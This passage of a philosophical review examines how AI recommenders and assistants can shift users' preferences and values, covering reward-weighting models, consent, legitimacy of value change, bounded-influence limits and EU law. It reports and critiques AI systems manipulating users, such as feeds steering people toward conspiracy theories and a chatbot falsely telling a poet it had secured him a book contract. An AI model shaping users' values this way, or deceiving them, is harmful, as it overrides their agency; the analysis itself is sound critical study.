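U_average = Σ_k α_k Σ_t R_{θ_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The θ_k are the cognitive states the person goes through, and the weights α_k add up to 1. The self in each state θ_k scores every step, and α_k is the weight given to its scores. Putting all the weight on the first self gives initial reward, and putting it all on the last self gives final reward. Real-time reward differs because each self scores only its own step.

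Suppose the original Bob has weight α and the believer has weight 1 − α. Showing conspiracy theories at every step gives a reward of −100α + 100(1 − α) = 100 − 200α per step, and doing nothing gives 10, so the system will convert him if α is below 0.45. If the self at each step had equal weight, the original Bob would have a third of the total over three steps and less over a longer period, so the system would convert him.

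Derek needs the opposite treatment. With the invented figures, a year as a poet is worth 10α − 10(1 − α) = 20α − 10, which is above zero if α, the weight on his ambitious self, is more than half. A weight of 0.48 for the first self would protect both men, but with slightly different figures no single weight would. The same weight would also leave Diana on the couch.

A designer could use different weights for different people. The original Bob might get 0.8 and the tired Diana 0.3, because the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise does Diana good. This is an advantage of the average over a single fixed formula, since it can treat the two cases differently and shows where the designer's judgement comes in. But the reward functions don't supply that judgement, so the designer still has to decide whom to serve when choosing the weights.

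The average is also less safe when a machine uses it than when a person does. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child can choose among only a limited range of future selves, but a system that learns from millions of users can search for the change that produces the most enthusiastic self. Even if the original Bob's score had a weight of 0.9, a fanatical future Bob who scored the content at 1,100 would outweigh him, since 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,100 = 20, which is more than 10. Putting every self's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but it would also treat mild and intense preferences alike.

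Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant advance, but they worry that a system reassessing the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the utilities. When Bob gives the first conspiracy theory a utility of −100, he may already have allowed for how much he cares about the happy believer he could become. If so, weighting the believer again would count that future self twice.

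### How the preferences changed

If a designer can't distinguish Bob from Diana by their scores, she needs to know how each of them came to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper about people whose moral feedback to AI systems varies over time, separates "legitimate" changes, which a system should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. If someone gives a different answer after properly considering the information in front of her, the later answer should count. If she is still forming her preferences, developers may need to show her more cases and wait for those preferences to settle.

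This is more selective than final reward, because a later preference's authority depends on how it arose. But showing people more cases isn't neutral either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the odds were the same.

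The preferences of people who supply training data can change too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although the training treats their labels as independent. A reward model meant to capture someone's initial preferences may therefore mix preferences they held at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect the same of most current methods, which also combine feedback from many people. In effect, the developer has privileged a set of preferences that nobody chose and that may not match any one person's.

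Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how a person's preferences change over time instead of choosing the preferences of one moment. They want changes to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound evidence, protected against manipulation and empowering when the future is uncertain. The requirement of sound evidence separates Bob from Diana, because Bob changes by coming to believe false things. Derek's case is harder, because his assistant needn't deceive him. Endorsement on reflection still leaves open which preferences the system should serve, because the ambitious Derek and the unhappy poet may each endorse his own.

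Their account of preferences is more helpful. They distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Diana's change from tired to energetic may be only a change in what she wants this evening, and she may have valued her fitness all along. Bob's change affects much more of how he sees the world. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a cognitive state includes all of these kinds of preference, so an objection based on a passing mood can rule out a policy as easily as one based on a lifelong commitment. A designer who could distinguish them might let the trainer overrule Diana when she is tired without letting the recommender overrule Bob.

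The model also can't directly represent preferences about changing. Its reward functions score what the system does and what happens in the world, but not the move from one reward function to another. The village woman might enjoy recordings of the hymns she grew up with and still not want them to make her a believer again. A system that tracked only how much she liked each recording would keep playing them. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate such changes explicitly. The system could then learn that she would refuse to become a believer again, although she would rate the change quite differently if it happened.

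## Whether users can consent to an AI system that shapes their values

If a music app correctly predicted that the village woman would refuse to become a believer again, it could stop playing hymns for her, or it could ask her before playing more. Asking looks simpler, since she is competent to decide and nobody forces her to use the app. If she understood what the hymns might do and said yes, she could hardly complain afterwards.

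People influence one another's values all the time without asking. A novelist doesn't need her readers' permission to change how they think about marriage. But readers know that a novelist has a point of view, and they can argue with it as they read. The user of a feed sees only a series of posts. She agreed to receive recommendations when she accepted the terms of service, but that agreement doesn't cover changes in her values that the company knew about and didn't mention.

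A company could tell users about such effects. X, for example, could tell new users that in one experiment its algorithmic feed moved people's policy priorities in a conservative direction. Someone who read this and kept using X would have accepted a fairly specific risk. But this kind of consent has four problems, some of which also apply to schools, friends and therapists.

### Feeds compared with schools, friends and therapy

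One difficulty is that there is no single moment when the user chooses. A patient taking a psychedelic consents before the session. Someone who uses a feed every day makes thousands of small choices about what to watch and may never make one about her values, so she is drifting. Friendship also lacks such a moment, since nobody decides on a particular day to let a friend change them. Schools have a moment of enrolment, but parents usually make that decision and the effects take years. Consent works much better in therapy, because the client chooses to attend each session and can ask whether she is changing in the way she hoped.

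The provider also may not know the direction of the change. A program that maximises viewing time could make one user more devout and another more cynical without anyone at the company finding out. By contrast, parents can guess from a school's curriculum some of the values it will encourage, and a therapist normally agrees aims with the client. Friends can't predict their effects either, but a company has less excuse for not knowing, because it has records of millions of people and can run experiments. Outsiders are less able to discover the effects. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that when a system influences each person differently, people lack a shared experience on which to base a public complaint.

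The party asking for consent may profit from the change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Therapists and private schools also charge money, and a therapist paid by the session gains when a client keeps coming, but the fee doesn't usually depend on what the client comes to value. A religious school is more like the company, since it may gain lifelong members by shaping its students' values. A financial interest doesn't make consent invalid, since patients can consent to an operation recommended by a surgeon who will be paid for it. But it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check what it tells people.

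Finally, an AI system that changes a user's values can also cause the user to approve of the change later. Other influences can do this too. People who have been to university tend to think well of universities, and someone whose friend taught her to love football will be glad he did. But a pupil has other teachers and a family, and other people influence us besides any one friend. A friend also can't test thousands of ways of winning approval on millions of people, as a company does when it trains a chatbot on users' ratings.

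A friend therefore shares more of these difficulties than a school or a therapist does. He differs from a feed mainly in that he usually has no revenue at stake and can be changed in return. The woman who learns to love football may teach him to like opera. A feed also adapts to its user, but only to do better at whatever the company measures.

### Consent to the use of data

Pistilli and Trevelin explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that when a company relies on consent to process personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a clear act of agreement that is freely given, specific and informed. The person must agree to each purpose and be able to withdraw consent at any time.

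Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI makes this standard very hard to meet. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might later say in his voice. If he withdraws, the company can't easily remove the influence of his recordings from a model it has already trained.

They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which consenting reduces a person's later control over her life. For example, someone lets a platform collect her data, which it uses to choose what she sees and how it presents her to others. This may reinforce some sides of her identity and suppress others. Similarly, a borrower who shares her financial history may help train a system that later restricts her credit.

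As it stands, this argument applies to too many cases. People who marry or take out a mortgage also limit their later options, and few people think this invalidates their consent. Such limits are worrying when the person can't foresee them and someone else can keep changing them. A company could also have valid consent for every piece of data it holds without having permission to alter its users' values.

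The difficulty of withdrawing consent does apply to values, and it is worse there. Engineers can retrain a model without the actor's recordings, though at great expense, but there is no equivalent way to remove the effects of posts a person has read. Leaving a feed stops its future influence, but the experiment on X suggests that leaving may do little to undo its past influence.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

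Another approach is to judge how a change comes about, whether or not there was a moment when the person could have consented to it. The researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, and the posts that follow it, sets out what she calls the value change problem. It has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable. People's values change over their lives and are often uncertain or unfinished, and transformative experience and aspiration are further ways in which they change.
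2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are illegitimate.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will be increasingly able to do so.

She concludes that designers should build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same three claims and draws the same conclusion.

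Legitimacy here depends on how values change, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann borrows the term from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate even if its policies are poor. She illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

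Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, although both end up with the same love of jazz. Ammann explains this by how far each directed the process and could slow it, stop it or change its course. Finley's case is mixed, because nobody coerced them but they did little to direct the change, and the recommender served the company's interests more than Finley's. Ammann presents this account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

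Ammann draws two risks from the problem. The first is that systems that predict what people want can also change what they want, as recommenders may already do. She connects this to "performative power", a measure of how far a firm can change people through an algorithm it runs. The second is that a system prevents changes that should have been possible. If people have to spell out their values too explicitly, they may stop examining them, which Ammann calls value collapse. For example, an assistant might record that a man puts his career first and plan every week around it, so he never has a free afternoon to discover that he cares about painting.

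Ammann's test works fairly well for an AI tutor that an adult has chosen. A woman who wants to understand economics can ask the tutor for its reasons, disagree, and stop after a month. If she comes to care more about efficiency, she has had a large part in the change. The test is harder to apply to a ten-year-old whose school requires the tutor. He can't stop, and if the tutor praises quick answers he may come to value speed over care. But he couldn't choose his human teachers either, so compulsory schooling would also fail a strict version of the test. Children need a different standard, based on their interests and on whether they will later be able to question what they learned. Ammann wants to examine parenting and education more closely.

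A therapy chatbot is a mixed case even for adults. Suppose a woman asks one to help her worry less. She has chosen this change and can close the app whenever she likes. Over several months, the chatbot also describes her husband as controlling, and she comes to value independence over loyalty. She didn't ask for this second change, and she relies on the chatbot's judgement about whether it is good for her. Becoming calmer may be legitimate while the change in her priorities isn't. If the chatbot instead kept endorsing her unhealthy patterns of thought, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, it would change nothing, but on Ammann's view it would still wrong her by preventing a change she might otherwise have made.

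The test is incomplete unless being able to change course includes learning where the changes are leading while one still cares about the answer. The user of an engagement feed can stop at any moment, which seems to give her more control than a patient has in the middle of a psychedelic session. But to correct a change, she has to notice it and mind it. Most people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X. The woman in the model who becomes devout in ten small steps could have turned back at any point but never wanted to.

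With that addition, the test is a useful guide to how a system should treat people, but it doesn't replace consent. Elsa might have asked the cult for this treatment, knowing what it involved and that she couldn't interrupt it, just as patients agree to operations. Ammann's test would count against the change because Elsa can't correct its course, but a defender of consent would say she was entitled to give up that control for a while.

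### Systems that raise questions

Koralus proposes a way for an assistant to change people's views while leaving them in charge. He thinks people will need AI systems to cope with the number of choices they face, but that a system that steered each choice would take over their lives. He would have the assistant raise questions instead, as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure a student has considered the main questions about a topic, but the student may still reach a different conclusion from the tutor's.

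Koralus argues that a changed view can remain a person's own even if somebody else supplied the question that changed it. This depends on whether the question helps them towards what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which their judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. In his example, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. An app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. He wouldn't stand by that reason if he thought about it.

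This would help with some changes of values. Before recommending a tenth angry video, a feed could ask the user whether she wants to spend her evenings this way. An assistant could ask the village woman what she would miss in the city. But whoever chooses the questions still has a good deal of influence. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view guides which questions the tutor asks, and that nobody can finally settle which range of questions is appropriate. A company that profits from returning believers could ask only about the loneliness of city life.

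He therefore wants people to own and control their assistants, with strong privacy and a market of competing systems. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the village woman still wouldn't know which standard to use. She might be able to answer every question equally well as a believer or as an unbeliever, and she would then be in equilibrium either way.

### Predictions about life-changing decisions

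An assistant can also affect someone's values by advising them on a single large decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou.

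Ji treats this as an extreme case of a wider problem, in which a system makes a future seem desirable and within reach before the person has worked out what it would mean to live it. The person appears to make a big choice knowingly, which Ullmann-Margalit called opting, but is following a path the system has laid out. Ji warns that a prediction can make a transformative choice look like an ordinary uncertain one. A model can estimate someone's chance of getting into medical school, but it can't predict what it will mean to her to become the person who lives that life.

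Such numbers are still useful, though the warning correctly describes what they leave out. Suppose an assistant tells a nineteen-year-old that 83% of people like her who became nurses were glad they did. Like other testimony, this is evidence about how she will feel if she becomes a nurse. It misleads her only if she takes it to show that nursing is the better choice by her present standard.

Ji makes three demands of systems used for such decisions. "Existential honesty" means saying what the prediction can't settle and which values it assumes. In the nursing example, the assistant would add that the work changes what people want, and that they answered the survey afterwards. "Ecological rationality" means taking account of people's circumstances. A student with well-informed parents can treat a recommendation as one opinion among several, but it may determine the choice of a student with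 no one else to ask. "Counterfactual reparation" means keeping alternatives open and helping people return to them, for example by recording the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving second chances to those it misled.

The last demand could compensate for some of what withdrawal can't undo. A university could readmit the student who left because of bad advice, even though nobody could restore the ambitions she had at nineteen. Ji doesn't settle how much a company would owe her, which would be hard to judge if she had come to prefer her new life.

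### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran go further than warnings and questions, and would forbid a system to use some policies even if they appear to serve a person's well-being. They require that the person endorse a change, but they measure her endorsement by her preferences at the end of the period, so this requirement has the same weakness as final reward. Their requirement of sound evidence forbids a system to increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. This protects Bob, but it protects the village woman less, because it excludes moral disagreements, and believers and unbelievers dispute whether her religious beliefs involve a factual error.

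Another limit, bounded influence, doesn't depend on anyone's approval. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Here θ_t is her preference state at step t, E[θ_t | π] is its average over the possible outcomes under π, and d is a measure of distance. The gap Δ(t) must never exceed δ_max, and the gaps over the whole period must add up to at most B.

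This is a good idea, but the formula has problems. Suppose a user's politics are scored from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and she would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that is equally likely to move her to −8 or to 8 leaves her expected position at 0. The gap is zero, so the policy passes however small the limits are, even though it is certain to make her an extremist. A designer could fix this by averaging the distances from the baseline instead, which would give 8.

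Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any time. If δ_max were 3, the system could move the user a distance of 3 from the baseline in a single step, but could never move her a distance of 4, even at her request and over twenty years. To limit speed, a designer would have to compare each step with the one before.

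The limits also depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that one might compare an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They also leave the size of each limit open, so someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

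### Preferences about how one's preferences may change

The user could decide some of this herself. Kanwal and Tran call their limits "meta-preferences", but designers would set most of them. Her own preferences about how she changes might be quite specific. She might welcome new music, refuse to become angrier with her neighbours, and want a warning before a feed drew her towards a religion.

A company could ask for these preferences when someone opens an account, then check every few months whether she has changed in a way she refused. This would give her a moment of choice, and the company wouldn't have to predict how she would change, because it would know which changes to look for. She would also answer before the feed had affected her, so it couldn't have produced her answers. However, many people have no settled views about which changes they would refuse, and the wording of the questions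 might create the preferences the company meant to record.

A more serious objection is that these preferences can shift too. Suppose the woman asks a feed not to make her angrier about politics. After a year she is angrier anyway, thinks that calm people are complacent, and deletes the instruction. If the company follows her new wishes, it has an incentive to change her preferences about how she changes. If it holds her to the old ones, she is in the position of Parfit's Russian, bound by a younger self she no longer agrees with. Asking her in advance how those preferences may change doesn't solve the problem, because her answer could shift in the same way.

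Edelman and colleagues argue that this difficulty arises because preferences don't contain the information needed to distinguish an endorsed change from manipulation, and that adding preferences about preferences doesn't supply it. Making the distinction requires an outside standard, such as an account of what counts as reflection. They propose richer models of value that record why people care about things and would treat an addiction differently from a commitment. They admit these models are still mostly theoretical.

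An outside standard could limit who may ask for permission, and when, without settling which values are best. For instance, a user could tighten her restrictions immediately, but loosening them would require a month away from the feed and a conversation with someone the company doesn't pay. She could still change her mind, so the rule wouldn't bind her as the Russian tried to bind himself. The company would gain less by wearing down her resistance, because it wouldn't control the conditions in which she decided to loosen the restrictions. A month is probably too short to undo a year's influence, but it would give her a chance to hear from people who don't share her feed.

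### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems whether or not the user consents. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way.

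These rules concern behaviour, decisions and harm, and they don't mention a change of values. A feed that gradually made someone care more about immigration, using accurate posts, would probably not break them. Even a clearer case can be hard to judge. Suppose an AI system had sent the subliminal messages that wore a man down until he adopted a child. He made a decision he would not otherwise have made, but he now loves the child and is glad he adopted. Whether he has suffered significant harm may depend on whether a court applies the standards he used to hold or those he holds now.

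The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting her interests or behaviour. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use.

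This gives people an alternative, which matters for voluntary consent, but the choice is about how their data is used. A feed that ranks posts by overall popularity needs no profile of the reader and could still make her angrier. The explanation must cover why a post is likely to appear, but not what a year of such posts does to people. The duty to offer an alternative also may not apply to a chatbot that someone consults every evening. The largest platforms must separately assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. They could use that assessment to study how their feeds change what users care about, but the Act doesn't list such changes as a risk.
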